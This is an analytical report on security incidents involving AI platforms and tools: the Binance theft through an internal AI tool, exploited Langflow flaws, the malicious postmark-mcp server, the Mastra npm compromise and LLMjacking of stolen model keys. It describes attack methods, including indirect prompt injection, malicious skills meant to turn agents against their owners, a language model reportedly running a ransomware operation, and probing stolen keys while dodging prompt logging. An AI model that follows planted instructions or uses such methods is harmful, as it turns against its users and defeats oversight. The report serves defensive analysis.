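Other figures in CrowdStrike's report help explain why this would appeal to attackers. In 2025, 82% of the company's detections involved no malware, up from 51% in 2020. Misuse of valid accounts was behind 35% of the cloud incidents it recorded. These figures suggest that many attackers already prefer to work through accounts and programs that the victim trusts, though they are not about AI. An agent with broad permissions would be another trusted program for attackers to use.

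The comparison with an insider is imperfect. A dishonest employee can plan for months and adapt when someone gets suspicious, while an injected instruction usually stops having an effect when the task ends, unless the agent stores it and reads it again later. But the agent is more dangerous in one respect, because a prompt that works on one copy may work on every copy, whereas bribing one employee does not corrupt the others.

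Some of the 2026 evidence fits the forecast. Criminals used the malicious OpenClaw skills that Trend Micro found to try to make agents work against their owners, but whether this worked depended on the model.

### The AI tool in the Binance theft

In a much more costly case, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026. The FBI blamed a North Korean hacking group, according to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026). Binance said in its *Security Incident Update* on 30 October that the attackers had probably got in through an engineer's compromised laptop. In a longer account published on 3 November, the company explained that the attackers had reached the laptop partly through an internal AI tool.

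In June, an engineer on Binance's wallet team tried to install a popular AI coding tool, clicked on a malicious advertisement, and ended up with a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program that Mac developers use to install other software. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who worked on the wallet team.

*It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026) bases its headline on this episode. Vibe coding means having an AI write software from descriptions in ordinary language. The headline goes too far. The engineer was looking for an AI coding tool when the advertisement appeared, but nobody attacked an AI system in June, and Binance closed off that first infection.

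The attackers gained lasting access in September. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) describes how someone posing as a project director contacted a second engineer through a real job-hunting site. A fake recruiter held the first interview and shared a social media account full of personal photos and videos to build trust. Near the end of a second interview, in a chat app, the interviewer asked the engineer to download an assignment onto a work computer. During setup, malicious code in the assignment replaced part of a genuine development tool with a version that took commands from the attackers. The computer's security software did not detect it.

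On 20 October the attackers used that computer to get into an internal AI tool, then used the tool to compromise the computers of two colleagues. One was the engineer from June, whose new machine held a token for deploying containers, which are packaged programs that run on a company's servers. The other was a software engineer on the wallet team.

Nine days later, the attackers logged in to the software engineer's computer, used the stolen credentials to deploy a container, and started a script that sent out withdrawals. Within four minutes, they had taken 233.46 million XRP from five Binance wallets and large amounts of two other cryptocurrencies from other wallets. AsiaOne reported that thefts were still occurring almost four hours after the first.

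The AI tool therefore extended the attackers' access from one computer to three, and one of the new ones held the token they needed. The tool was important to this theft but not irreplaceable, since intruders have many older ways of moving between computers on the same network.

Muncaster gives the date and result of this step but not the method, and does not mention prompt injection. It could have happened in at least three ways. The attackers may have used the tool as the second engineer, asking it to do things that the engineer had permission to do. They may have planted instructions where the colleagues' AI assistants would read them, which would be indirect prompt injection. Or they may have exploited an ordinary flaw in the software around the model.

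Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls. This is weak evidence for the first explanation, that the tool let one engineer's account do too much on other people's machines. A company would probably tighten access to any system that attackers had used, whatever their method.

The answer affects how well the Binance case supports CrowdStrike's insider forecast. If the attackers planted instructions that turned an agent against its users, the case is close to what CrowdStrike predicted. If they logged in as an engineer and used the AI tool with that engineer's access, the compromised insider was the engineer's account, and the tool was one of the things it could open. That would resemble the Nx incident.

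### Whether AI was the only new element

Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new thing about the theft was the victim's AI tool, not any AI the attacker had. He lists the other steps as a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and a deployment permission that was too broad, and says none of them required a model.

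The history of such thefts supports him on those other steps, because hackers of this kind could already steal enormous sums before they had a victim's AI tool to use. CrowdStrike describes how the North Korean group PRESSURE CHOLLIMA stole $1.46 billion in cryptocurrency in February 2025, then the largest single theft ever reported, by delivering tampered software to the victim through a supplier. Its account of that theft doesn't mention AI.

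Segal's point may apply even to the step he leaves out. Intruders have long tried to take over the software that companies use to install programs or run commands on employees' computers. If Binance's tool had that kind of access and the attackers just used it, the access mattered more than the model. The AI would be essential only if it did something an ordinary administration tool could not, such as following instructions hidden in a document.

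He also calls this the first large incident whose public record raises the question of what hackers can do with a company's own AI tools. That is true only if "large" is measured in money. The Nx attack, which had far more victims, raised the same question more than a year earlier. But the AI tools used in that attack only searched machines that were already infected, whereas Binance's tool helped the attackers reach computers they did not yet control.

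## Security flaws in platforms for building AI agents

It is unclear how the Binance attackers took over the company's internal AI tool. The method used against Langflow, the AI development platform in CrowdStrike's report, is public. Langflow servers ran code that strangers sent them, and the attack did not involve tricking a model.

### What a Langflow server holds

Langflow is an open-source web application in which users place boxes on a screen and connect them with lines. For the shop's email program, one box might receive a customer's message, another might look up the order, and a third might send both to a language model. Each box runs a short Python program that the user can open and rewrite.

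A Langflow server can hold keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud, along with database connections, according to *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), an analysis by the cloud security company Sysdig. A typical server keeps these credentials in environment variables, so an intruder who can run one command can read them all. An intruder on the shop's server would get access to customers' orders and a model key, and the shop would be billed for any use of that key.

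Owners also have a reason to put Langflow on the internet. *Same Target, Different Playbooks* (Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity, 2026), an analysis for the security company VulnCheck, points out that Langflow can publish an agent as a page where outsiders can try it without installing anything.

### A code check that ran the code

Because users can write their own Python, Langflow has a function that checks whether their code is valid. Before version 1.3.0, anyone who could reach the server over the network could use this function without logging in, and the check involved running the code.

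Sunkavally (2025), in *Unsafe at Any Speed*, describes noticing the function within minutes of opening Langflow's source code for Horizon3.ai, a company that sells automated break-in tests. Exploiting it took more thought because the check ran only function definitions, and defining a function in Python normally doesn't run the code inside it. But a definition can include extra expressions that Python evaluates immediately, so an attacker could put commands there and take over the server with a single request.

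MITRE's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025), an entry in the public catalog of known vulnerabilities, classifies the flaw as missing authentication and rates its severity 9.8 out of 10.

Langflow's developers fixed the flaw in version 1.3.0 by requiring a login, but the function still ran code. Sunkavally thought this made little difference to people with accounts, because Langflow already gave every logged-in user "remote code execution as a feature". Langflow also had no sandbox to keep code from reaching the rest of the server, so only the login kept strangers from getting the server's keys.

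### From bug report to attacks

Horizon3.ai reported the flaw on 22 February 2025 and tried four channels in five days before DataStax, the company then backing Langflow, acknowledged it. The developers had a fix by 5 March and released it in version 1.3.0 on 31 March. The CVE entry followed on 7 April. On 9 April someone else published working exploit code, and Horizon3.ai published its full technical account the same day because the exploit was already public.

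VulnCheck dates the first known exploitation to 12 April, so owners had 12 days to install the new version, five of them after the CVE entry appeared. On 5 May the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its KEV catalog of exploited vulnerabilities and gave federal agencies until 26 May to deal with it. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in AI Builder Langflow Under Attack* gives the listing date as 5 April, which must be a mistake, since the flaw had no public CVE entry by then.

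### What attackers did with the servers

CrowdStrike's fullest account of the attacks is in its *2025 Threat Hunting Report*, published six months before the 2026 report. CrowdStrike (2025) wrote that it had seen multiple attackers exploit the flaw in April 2025. Some changed the server's remote login settings or scheduled recurring tasks so they could return. Some copied password files and looked for cloud credentials. Others installed malware, including Cerber ransomware, XMRig (which mines cryptocurrency on the victim's processor) and VShell (which gives an attacker remote control).

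In the 2026 report, CrowdStrike says these attackers "abused users' trust in AI development platforms". This is a strange description, because the attack worked on any Langflow server that was online and out of date, whether or not anybody trusted Langflow.

Other attackers wanted to use the servers to flood websites with traffic. Paganini (2025) reported in *Flodrix botnet targets vulnerable Langflow servers* that Trend Micro's researchers had found criminals using the flaw to add servers to a botnet, a network of hijacked machines. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore warned of such attacks the next day in *Active Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in Langflow* (2025).

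Attackers were still using the flaw a year later. Reiter and colleagues set up real, deliberately vulnerable Langflow servers as decoys, and an intruder got into one through CVE-2025-3248 on 22 April 2026. The intruder returned in May with tools for hidden access and started mining cryptocurrency at the end of the month. In June the intruder turned off the server's audit log, used a second Langflow flaw to install more malware, and began scanning for other targets.

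In July 2026 Sysdig reported that an operator it called JadePuffer had also used the 2025 flaw to begin a ransomware attack. According to ManageEngine, Sysdig considers the attack the first documented ransomware operation that a language model ran from start to finish. Langflow's developers had fixed the flaw 15 months before Sysdig's report.

### The Cerber ransomware case

Ransomware is the most alarming item in CrowdStrike's account of Langflow, and the one with the least public detail. The 2026 report adds only that the Cerber operators distributed "hundreds of ransom notes", and the 2025 account just lists Cerber among the malware. CrowdStrike has not published how many victims there were, who they were or whether any paid, and there seems to be no other first-hand account.

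Ransomware often leaves a copy of its note in every folder it encrypts, so hundreds of ransom notes could come from a single victim's server.

CISA's catalog offers only weak support. It has a field for whether ransomware attackers are known to use each flaw. In a February 2026 copy kept by GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, the field for CVE-2025-3248 still read "Unknown", six months after CrowdStrike first mentioned Cerber. By late July it read "Known". The Cerber case could explain the change, but Sysdig's report on JadePuffer came out in the same period and is at least as likely an explanation.

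### Twelve exploited flaws by August 2026

Before 2026, CVE-2025-3248 was the only Langflow flaw that attackers were known to have exploited. By August 2026, Reiter and colleagues had counted 12, and CISA had listed six of them.

| Flaw | What an attacker could do | Exploitation listed by VulnCheck | Listed by CISA | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | Run code without logging in | 12 April 2025 | 5 May 2025 | 23 days |
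| CVE-2025-34291 | Take over a user's account through a malicious web page | 23 January 2026 | 21 May 2026 | 118 days |
| CVE-2026-0770 | Run code through the code-checking function | 14 February 2026 | 21 July 2026 | 157 days |
| CVE-2026-33017 | Run code through a feature for public agents | 19 March 2026 | 25 March 2026 | 6 days |
| CVE-2026-55255 | Get around a permission check | 26 June 2026 | 7 July 2026 | 11 days |
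| CVE-2026-9198 | Bypass the login and run code | 4 August 2026 | 4 August 2026 | None |

Given these gaps, a flaw's absence from CISA's catalog is poor evidence that nobody is exploiting it. VulnCheck's dates can be late too. An intruder used another flaw, CVE-2026-5027, to get into one of VulnCheck's decoys on 20 May, but VulnCheck did not list it as exploited until 8 June.

The jump from one flaw to 12 is probably due partly to closer attention, since VulnCheck set up its Langflow decoys in 2026. The company reports more than 15,000 successful attacks using three of the flaws, but these were on its decoys, and it gives no number of real victims.

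One of the 12 flaws dates from 2024. In 2025, Sunkavally called it "questionable" because exploiting it seemed to require either a stolen login or a server with no login. VulnCheck nevertheless listed it as exploited in August 2026.

CVE-2026-0770 concerns the same code-checking function that Sunkavally had reported. According to Resecurity, the developers did not stop the function from running code until version 1.10.1, released more than a year after they had put the function behind a login.

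Fixes for other flaws were slow as well. The security company Tenable reported CVE-2026-5027 in January 2026, and The Stack (2026) reports that the fix took six months. It probably took closer to three, because The Stack names 1.9.0 as the fixed version, and CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) gives that version's release date as 14 April. CrowdSec was writing about a different flaw, which exposed the key Langflow uses to sign login tokens. Between 19 and 31 August, the company saw attempts to exploit that flaw from 275 internet addresses.

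Holm Security's *Cybercriminals are hijacking Langflow servers for cloud keys* (2026) reports that in September Langflow's developers tightened the checks on user-written code and added an optional sandbox. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Langflow Flaw Under Attack* (2026) described new attempted attacks in October. On 28 October IBM, which now owns Langflow, disclosed two more flaws that attackers could exploit without an account, both rated 9.8. KIberblick's *Langflow* (2026), a German account of IBM's bulletin, says they affect every version from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8, so owners who had installed the September release had to update again.

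All 12 flaws are in one product, so they are limited evidence about AI platforms in general. Sysdig says attackers also increasingly target n8n, a workflow automation tool, for much the same reasons.

### From disclosure to exploitation

The fastest well-documented case is CVE-2026-33017, a flaw in Langflow. Langflow's developers published an advisory on the evening of 17 March 2026, and Sysdig saw the first attempt to exploit the flaw 20 hours later. The early attempts came from four addresses, probably controlled by one operator, and only tested whether the flaw worked. An attacker started copying environment variables almost 25 hours after the advisory.

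Sysdig's data comes from decoys it set up within hours of the advisory. The data is good evidence of how soon attackers started trying to exploit the flaw, but it can't show how many companies lost keys.

Sysdig also says that no public exploit code existed at the time and that the attackers worked from the advisory alone. But they may also have drawn on a working attack that depthfirst (2026) published on 10 February, five weeks before the advisory. That attack appears to use the same feature.

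CrowdStrike's figures for the first half of 2026 suggest that such speed is common. In August the company reported that, for flaws with public exploit code, 88% of the exploitation it had observed came within 48 hours of the code's release. This figure excludes flaws without public exploit code and does not show how many flaws attackers never use.

CVE-2026-0768 was a much slower case. Trend Micro's researchers reported it in July 2025, and it became public on 9 January 2026. GCVE (2026) dates the first known exploitation to 29 August, more than seven months later. Security Affairs' *Hackers Target Langflow in CVE-2026-0768 Attacks* (2026) quotes a VulnCheck executive saying there was still no known public exploit code, so the case would not count toward CrowdStrike's 88%. SecurityWeek (2026) reported more than 360 attempts against VulnCheck's decoys in Britain within days of the first attacks,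 with attackers looking for environment variables and secret keys.

### How much of this is specific to AI

CVE-2025-3248 is an ordinary web server flaw, and attackers mostly used it for common purposes such as running cryptocurrency miners and botnets, which work just as well on servers unrelated to AI. Akamai, a company that protects websites from traffic floods, similarly describes the goals of attackers who use the flaw to build botnets as pragmatic.

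In a press release subheading, CrowdStrike (2025) says that attackers "exploit AI agents", but the text below it describes attacks on the tools used to build them. The company's publicity about Nx later blurred a similar distinction. In the same 2025 release, Adam Meyers, who heads CrowdStrike's Counter Adversary Operations team, says attackers treat agents "like infrastructure" and go after them as they would a cloud console, a comparison that fits the Langflow attacks well.

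The *2025 Threat Hunting Report* goes further and predicts that trusted AI tools "will emerge as the next insider threat". An intruder who controls a Langflow server could presumably rewrite the agents on it, for example so that the shop's email program sent every customer's address to a stranger. That would be an attack on AI in a much stronger sense than the intrusions that CrowdStrike, Sysdig, and Reiter and colleagues describe in these accounts. In those, the intruders took credentials or computing power, or installed malware, but didn't change any agents.

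The case for treating AI platforms as a separate problem rests on what they connect to and how people deploy them. Their connections differ from those of other business servers in degree. Many business servers hold database passwords and cloud keys, and some are also built to run code that users write. Langflow does all of this, also holds keys to paid AI models, and can offer its agents to the public from the same server. A missing login check on such a server is likely to do its owner more harm than the same mistake on an ordinary website.

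It is harder to establish that organizations deploy AI tools with less care than other software. Sysdig says that data science teams run many Langflow servers and may not update them as promptly as a company's main systems. Sunkavally warned that a single installation unknown to the security team could be enough for a breach. Both claims are plausible, but they come from security vendors, and neither vendor gives figures. VulnCheck still found hundreds of vulnerable Langflow servers online in August 2026, but showing that AI was the reason would require comparing them with equally new and popular software unrelated to AI.

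One flaw in IBM's October bulletin does depend on a model. Langflow now has a built-in AI assistant that writes code for users, and according to KIberblick, someone with a low-privilege account could get it to write and submit code containing operating system commands. IBM rates this flaw 8.8. In early 2025 it would hardly have counted as a flaw, because any logged-in user could run code on the server directly.

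## Fake and poisoned AI components

Attackers got into Langflow servers through a flaw in software the owners were already running. They can also write malicious components themselves and wait for people to install them. CrowdStrike's 2026 report describes one such case, a fake connector for sending email. Its August follow-up adds a much larger case, in which a North Korean group poisoned a genuine framework for building AI agents.

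### How an agent comes to run strangers' code

Suppose the shop's developers want their email agent to send replies through Postmark, a service companies use for automatic email such as receipts and password resets. The agent needs an MCP server to connect to Postmark, and the quickest way to get one is to search npm, pick a package with the right name and install it with a single command.

That package usually depends on other packages, which depend on others in turn, and npm fetches them all. Package authors usually accept the version of a dependency they tested or any later compatible one, so that bug fixes arrive automatically. Malicious code can arrive the same way, in a package that nobody at the shop has heard of.

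Once the MCP server is running, it gives the agent a list of actions the server can perform, such as sending an email. When the model requests one, the server carries it out and returns a short result. The model receives the list and the result but not the server's code.

The server needs the shop's Postmark key to send email. If it runs on a developer's machine, it can normally also read whatever that developer can read. According to Koi, a company that sells checks on software packages, people routinely let such servers send email in their name, open their databases, run commands and use their credentials with other services. Koi also says developers often install these servers without telling the security team, so the servers don't appear in any inventory.

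Koi argues that MCP has no security model. The protocol governs the messages between an agent and a server, but it can't control what else the server does with them. A company can confine a server to a sandbox, but it has to set that up itself.

### The line added to postmark-mcp

Postmark kept the code for its MCP server in a public GitHub repository but had not published the server on npm, so the name postmark-mcp was still available there. A software developer in Paris with no connection to Postmark copied the code and published it on npm under that name.

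Koi counted 15 versions that worked as expected. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy (BCC) of every email the server sent to an extra address, which the other recipients couldn't see. The address used the domain of a website selling Paris-themed gifts, which Koi thinks was another of the developer's projects.

The line that copied in the outside address was ordinary code inside the server. It ran after the model had handed over the message, so the attacker didn't need to deceive the model or inject a prompt, and the requested email still went out. The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* incorrectly describes the line as telling agents to copy in the address.

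The line affected only outgoing email that passed through this server. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* reports that the line let the server reset passwords, which seems to be a misreading of Koi's point that the copied emails could include password resets. That would still be serious, because whoever received the copy might be able to use the reset link before the customer did.

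The developer did not reply when Koi asked for an explanation, but deleted the package from npm. Existing installations would continue copying email until users removed them. Postmark said that it had nothing to do with the package and that its own service was unaffected. It advised users to remove the package, check their email logs and consider changing any credentials they had sent by email.

CrowdStrike attributes the package to "threat actors", whereas Koi describes a single developer with a real name and a record of genuine projects. The motive is unknown.

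### How long it behaved well, and how many people used it

*Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency response team, ThaiCERT, dates the first upload to 15 September 2025 and version 1.0.16 to 17 September. All the harmless versions therefore came out within about two days, which is hardly enough time to build up trust in a tool. These dates don't fit Koi's description of the attack as a long deception. Koi warns that a tool can be legitimate for months before it turns malicious, and says developers had come to rely on this one every day.

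Koi also says its software detected the change as soon as it appeared. Koi published its report eight days later, on 25 September, and OSV's database entry, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), followed early the next morning.

The package's short lifetime probably also explains why sources disagree about its downloads. Koi reports 1,500 "every single week", while Paubox, an email security company, reports 1,643 in total. npm displays a package's downloads over the previous seven days, and this one existed for only about ten, so npm could easily have shown about 1,500 when Koi looked. Both numbers can be right, but Paubox's total is the better guide to how far the package spread.

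Even 1,643 is a count of downloads, not users. npm counts every fetch, including those by mirrors and security scanners, which can fetch all 16 versions of the package. Some people who installed it will have had a harmless version, so Koi's statement that every weekly download was still compromised can't be correct.

Koi estimates that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen each day. It assumes that about 20% of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, which gives 300 organizations, and that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Koi calls this a guess, but others have repeated the numbers without that warning. Infosecurity Magazine's version starts from 15,000 users, ten times Koi's weekly download figure.

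Koi established that the code would copy the email of anyone who used that version. No public account includes a victim's name or the number of emails that reached the outside address.

Koi called postmark-mcp the first malicious MCP server found in real use. CrowdStrike's February press release used the plural "servers", and a later case gave that wording more support. In June 2026, OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) recorded an npm package that impersonated the official MCP server for the Postgres database. The package sent out details of the user's machine as soon as it was installed, so the attack would have worked even if no agent ever used the package.

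### A fake Teams call at Mastra

Mastra, an open-source framework for building AI agents, consists of more than a hundred packages that developers install from npm. In June 2026, attackers published malicious versions of most of them.

Penligent's *Mastra npm Supply Chain Attack, What easy-day-js Did and How to Respond* relays Mastra's incident report. An employee with publishing rights received a message from a LinkedIn account the attackers had already taken over. They arranged a call, during which the employee clicked a suspicious link. Mastra (2026) describes the call as a fake Teams call that led to the takeover of an npm account.

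Mastra required its maintainers to use two-factor authentication, but anyone with a publishing token could still upload to its packages. Nx had left the same gap ten months earlier. Mastra has since closed its own gap.

Several early reports gave a different cause. Snyk's *A forgotten contributor account compromised the entire Mastra npm package scope* (2026) attributes the attack to an old login that nobody had revoked, and Cloudsmith's *Inside the Mastra npm supply chain attack* says it belonged to a former contributor. Mastra's own explanation is more likely to be right, since the company knows who works for it. CrowdStrike's August report also says the attackers approached an employee, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026). Removing old accounts would not have prevented this attack, though it is still sensible.

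### The malicious package underneath

The attackers put the malware in a separate package called easy-day-js and barely changed Mastra's own code. The package imitated dayjs, a date library that developers download about 57 million times a week.

According to Microsoft's (2026) reconstruction, the attackers published version 1.11.21 of easy-day-js, a clean copy of the real library, at 07:05 UTC on 16 June. At 01:01 the next morning they published version 1.11.22, which added only an install script. Within minutes they began uploading new versions of Mastra's packages, each with easy-day-js as an added dependency.

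The Mastra packages required version 1.11.21 of a dependency or any later compatible version. According to Aikido's *Over 140 popular Mastra npm packages hit by supply chain attack*, anyone who checked 1.11.21 would have found nothing wrong with it, but npm installed 1.11.22.

Reading Mastra's source code on GitHub would not have revealed the attack, because the attackers uploaded their versions straight to npm and changed nothing on GitHub. But the packages showed signs of tampering. OSV's *MAL-2026-5996* (2026), the record for one of them, notes that the package's code never used the date library it had suddenly started to require. Microsoft noticed that an automated process had published every earlier version of the main package, whereas someone had uploaded the malicious version by hand, from an account with an anonymous email address.

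The install script fetched a second program from the attackers' server. That program ran in the background on Windows, Mac and Linux, and restarted whenever the user logged in. It reported the machine's installed software, its browser history and any of 166 cryptocurrency wallet extensions it found in the browser, then waited for further commands.

Snyk described the malware as a wallet stealer. Penligent describes it more narrowly, based on work by the security companies JFrog and Socket. The sample they analyzed listed the wallets on a machine but did not copy their contents. However, the attackers could send further code to any machine that looked promising. Microsoft saw them do this on some Windows machines, where they installed a second backdoor, set Microsoft's antivirus software to ignore a system folder, and created a service with full control of the computer.

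All of this began when a developer or an automated build installed a Mastra package, whether or not anyone used it to build or run an agent.

### How far the Mastra attack reached

Mastra learned of the attack at about 03:45 UTC, two and a half hours after the first malicious upload in its timeline. By 06:57 it had removed 110 of the malicious versions and marked the other six, which it couldn't remove, as unsafe. The poisoned packages were therefore available for at most five and three-quarter hours.

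Wiz's *Mastra packages trojanized with malicious dependency* gives the same number of affected packages as Mastra, while most other companies found more.

| Source | Packages | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Mastra's incident report, relayed by Penligent | 116 | Malicious packages published with the stolen token |
| Wiz | 116 | Packages republished within 27 minutes |
| CrowdStrike | At least 131 | Packages given the malicious dependency |
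| Aikido | 141 | Packages given the malicious dependency |
| Snyk | 142 | Packages covered by Mastra's clean-up |
| JFrog | 143 | Affected Mastra packages, not counting easy-day-js |

CrowdStrike has not explained its figure. It matches the number of packages for which Mastra first prepared clean releases, according to Penligent, so it may come from there. The differences hardly matter to anyone checking whether they were affected.

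A more important mistake is in CrowdStrike's press release, which says the group put a malicious package into "131 trusted Mastra AI frameworks". Mastra is one framework, but a reader who didn't know that would think the attackers had compromised 131 separate products. CrowdStrike's blog post and its web page for the report (CrowdStrike, 2026) correctly refer to 131 packages of an AI framework.

Figures for Mastra's popularity vary even more. Aikido gives 918,000 weekly downloads for the core package alone. *Mastra npm Supply Chain Attack* (Likhith, 2026), written for StepSecurity, gives over 1.1 million a week for the affected packages combined, or roughly 5 million a month. Wiz gives more than 28 million a month. The companies must be counting different things, and none of these figures measures how many machines were infected.

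If downloads of the core package were spread evenly over the week, there would have been about 31,000 in five and three-quarter hours. The number of infections was probably much lower, because many projects specify exact versions and would have kept fetching an older, clean release. Some developers also turn install scripts off, and automated builds download the same package repeatedly.

Microsoft's description of the second backdoor is the best public evidence that the attack had victims, but it doesn't include a count of them. There seems to be no public figure for money or credentials stolen through Mastra, and no report that the attackers altered anyone's AI agent.

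### Whether the attackers wanted AI

On 19 June, Microsoft attributed the attack with high confidence to a North Korean group it calls Sapphire Sleet, which mainly steals cryptocurrency. The group had used the same backdoor and some of the same servers in earlier campaigns. In August, CrowdStrike blamed the attack on a group it calls STARDUST CHOLLIMA, which Microsoft says overlaps with Sapphire Sleet. Mastra says only that the attack "appears to trace back" to North Korea.

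CrowdStrike concludes that "trusted AI building blocks are becoming supply chain targets". Its *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) calls the AI ecosystem the next battleground for supply chain attacks. The Mastra case shows that attackers can reach many AI developers through one framework, but it is weaker evidence that they chose the framework because of AI.

In March 2026, the same group had used stolen maintainer credentials to poison Axios, a very popular JavaScript package that makes web requests and has nothing to do with AI. Mastra also linked the call to similar approaches that maintainers of other well-known TypeScript projects had reported. The group appears to be targeting popular JavaScript software generally, some of which is now for building agents.

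Cloudsmith takes the opposite view, arguing that AI frameworks attract attackers because the machines that run them hold keys for language models and cloud services. That is plausible, and the attackers could have ordered their malware to collect such keys. But the part of the malware that ran automatically looked for cryptocurrency wallets, as one would expect from this group whatever software it had poisoned.

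CrowdStrike says npm packages made up 87% of the malicious software registry threats it identified in the first half of 2026. That figure covers software of every kind, so it reflects attackers' preference for npm more than anything specific to AI.

### Project files that run when opened

CrowdStrike says another North Korean group, FAMOUS CHOLLIMA, used "trusted AI-centric development environments" to break into cryptocurrency and blockchain companies. The group is better known for getting its members hired as remote IT workers under false identities.

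According to Cyber Daily (2026), the group set up several plausible-looking projects on GitHub in January and February 2026, with malicious scripts among the files. When a victim opened a project, a terminal built into the development environment automatically ran the scripts' commands, which gave the attackers access.

CrowdStrike calls this one of the most sophisticated examples of "AI Supply Chain Compromise", a category in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. Based on Cyber Daily's description, the label fits only loosely. The projects were fake, so the attackers did not have to compromise an existing supplier, and the description does not mention a model processing input or choosing actions. Ordinary code editors can also run a project's commands when someone opens it, usually after asking whether the user trusts the project. The AI tools would matter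 if the AI-centered environments did not ask that question, or if an assistant ran the commands by itself. Otherwise, the campaign was an attack on software developers who happened to be using AI tools.

### A connector planted through a flaw

CrowdStrike's August report includes another malicious MCP server. According to SiliconANGLE, one of the company's honeypots, or decoys, captured an exploit that carried the server's configuration, so the attack did not rely on a developer choosing the server from a registry.

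This kind of configuration tells an AI application which MCP servers to start. This one would have made the application start a server that read the application's environment variables and sent configuration data to an outside address. Intruders on Langflow servers also sought environment variables.

With this method, the attacker's program would run as one of the application's own connectors, which a busy administrator might not question. It would also restart with the application for as long as the configuration stayed in place. But CrowdStrike reported a single capture, on a decoy with no real user, which shows only that someone tried the method.

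### Impersonating a project or poisoning a real one

The people behind postmark-mcp and the Mastra attack both relied on developers trusting a name. The fake Postmark connector took very little effort to make, requiring only a copy of some public code, an unclaimed name and one added line. Its reach was limited because every victim had to find it and choose it, and it was downloaded 1,643 times in about ten days.

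Taking over a genuine project is harder. The Mastra attackers had to gain an employee's trust, get through a video call without raising suspicion, and prepare a convincing date library in advance. But this let them reach people who had chosen Mastra long before and only installed the latest version. The Nx attacker got the same advantage by stealing a publishing token.

A popular project also has more people watching it. Security companies noticed the Mastra packages within hours, and the project's owner could remove them. The malicious version of postmark-mcp was out for eight days before Koi's report, and Postmark could not delete it because someone else owned the package. Fakes may well last longer in general, but two cases are too few to show it.

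A developer could have spotted the fake connector by checking Postmark's documentation, which did not list an npm package. The same check would not have exposed the Mastra attack, because the name, the publisher's account and the code on GitHub were all genuine. The only warning signs were how the new versions reached npm and what they depended on, which included the imitation date library.

The postmark-mcp attack was much smaller than the Mastra one, but much closer to an attack on an AI system. The Mastra malware would have worked just as well in a package for drawing charts, while the fake connector stole email as it did the job an agent had given it. An ordinary email library with the same added line would also have copied messages, so AI was not strictly necessary. But an agent can send hundreds of emails that no person looks at. Turning off install scripts would have stopped the Mastra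 malware from starting, but it would not have stopped the connector, which stole email only when the agent used it.

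## Stolen access to models and AI services

A thief who already has a company's key to a language model can send the model requests from anywhere, and the provider bills the company. Security companies call this LLMjacking. The thief doesn't need anyone to install software, as the makers of the fake Postmark connector and the Mastra malware did. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024), written for Sysdig, describes an early case. The intruders took cloud credentials from a server running an outdated version of Laravel, a framework for building websites, then looked for models they could access with those credentials.

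### Where the keys leak

With every request, a program that uses a model usually sends the provider an API key, a long string that works like a password. Companies that get their models through a cloud platform use a cloud key, which may also give access to their servers and files. Someone chatting with a model in a browser has a session token, which keeps them logged in.

The Nx malware and the intruders on Langflow servers collected keys like these, but a thief doesn't always need malware. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) searched 10 million popular websites and found 1,748 working keys to 14 services, though the count isn't specific to AI. About half of the keys disappeared within two weeks after the researchers warned the owners.

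Thieves also get credentials from infected personal computers. In *Inside the underground market for AI access*, Kirk (2026) analyzed a set of stolen data for Okta. Information-stealing malware had taken the data from 5,871 machines, and someone released it on Telegram in August 2026. It contained thousands of valid session tokens for technology and AI companies, and dozens of working API keys. A session token is especially useful to a thief because its owner has already entered the password and passed any second login check.

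### Finding out what a key opens

The intruders in Brucato's case had a script that tested keys against ten AI services. To find out whether a stolen key could access a model on Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models, they sent a request with a deliberately invalid setting. Bedrock rejected the setting if the key had access and refused access if it didn't, so the intruders could check the key without running the model.

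They also checked whether the owner was recording prompts. Amazon's standard activity log records that someone called a model but not the prompt they sent, and owners have to turn on fuller recording.

The script referred to a free program that pools many keys and passes other people's requests through them. A thief can use it to sell access without giving buyers the keys. The program's makers say it will not use an Amazon key if prompt recording is on, supposedly to protect privacy.

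### Who buys stolen access

Some buyers want to use a model for crime. Providers close accounts they connect with malicious activity, and payments leave a trail for investigators, as Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* points out. Other buyers want a model they can't afford or can't get in their country. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) attributes the growth of an unofficial market partly to researchers in places such as China, where providers restrict access to their best models.

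Kirk found sellers offering 70% to 90% off official prices. A thief can afford any discount, since someone else is paying for the model.

Intruders with cloud keys can also make money in an older way, by mining cryptocurrency on the victim's servers. SiliconANGLE describes a case from CrowdStrike's August report in which an intruder mined about $41,000 worth of Monero at an American technology company. Unlike mining, reselling model access requires customers, but the thief doesn't have to start any servers.

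### What the owner pays

Brucato worked out a worst case from the published price of Anthropic's Claude 2 in May 2024. Providers charge by the token, a piece of text that is often a short word or part of a longer one. Claude 2 cost $0.008 per 1,000 tokens of input and $0.024 per 1,000 tokens of output, or $0.016 on average if a thief sends and receives equal amounts. Amazon's initial limit was 500,000 tokens a minute in each region, meaning each of the areas where it runs data centers. A thief who stayed at that limit in four regions all day would cost the owner:

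500 × $0.016 × 60 minutes × 24 hours × 4 regions = $46,080 a day

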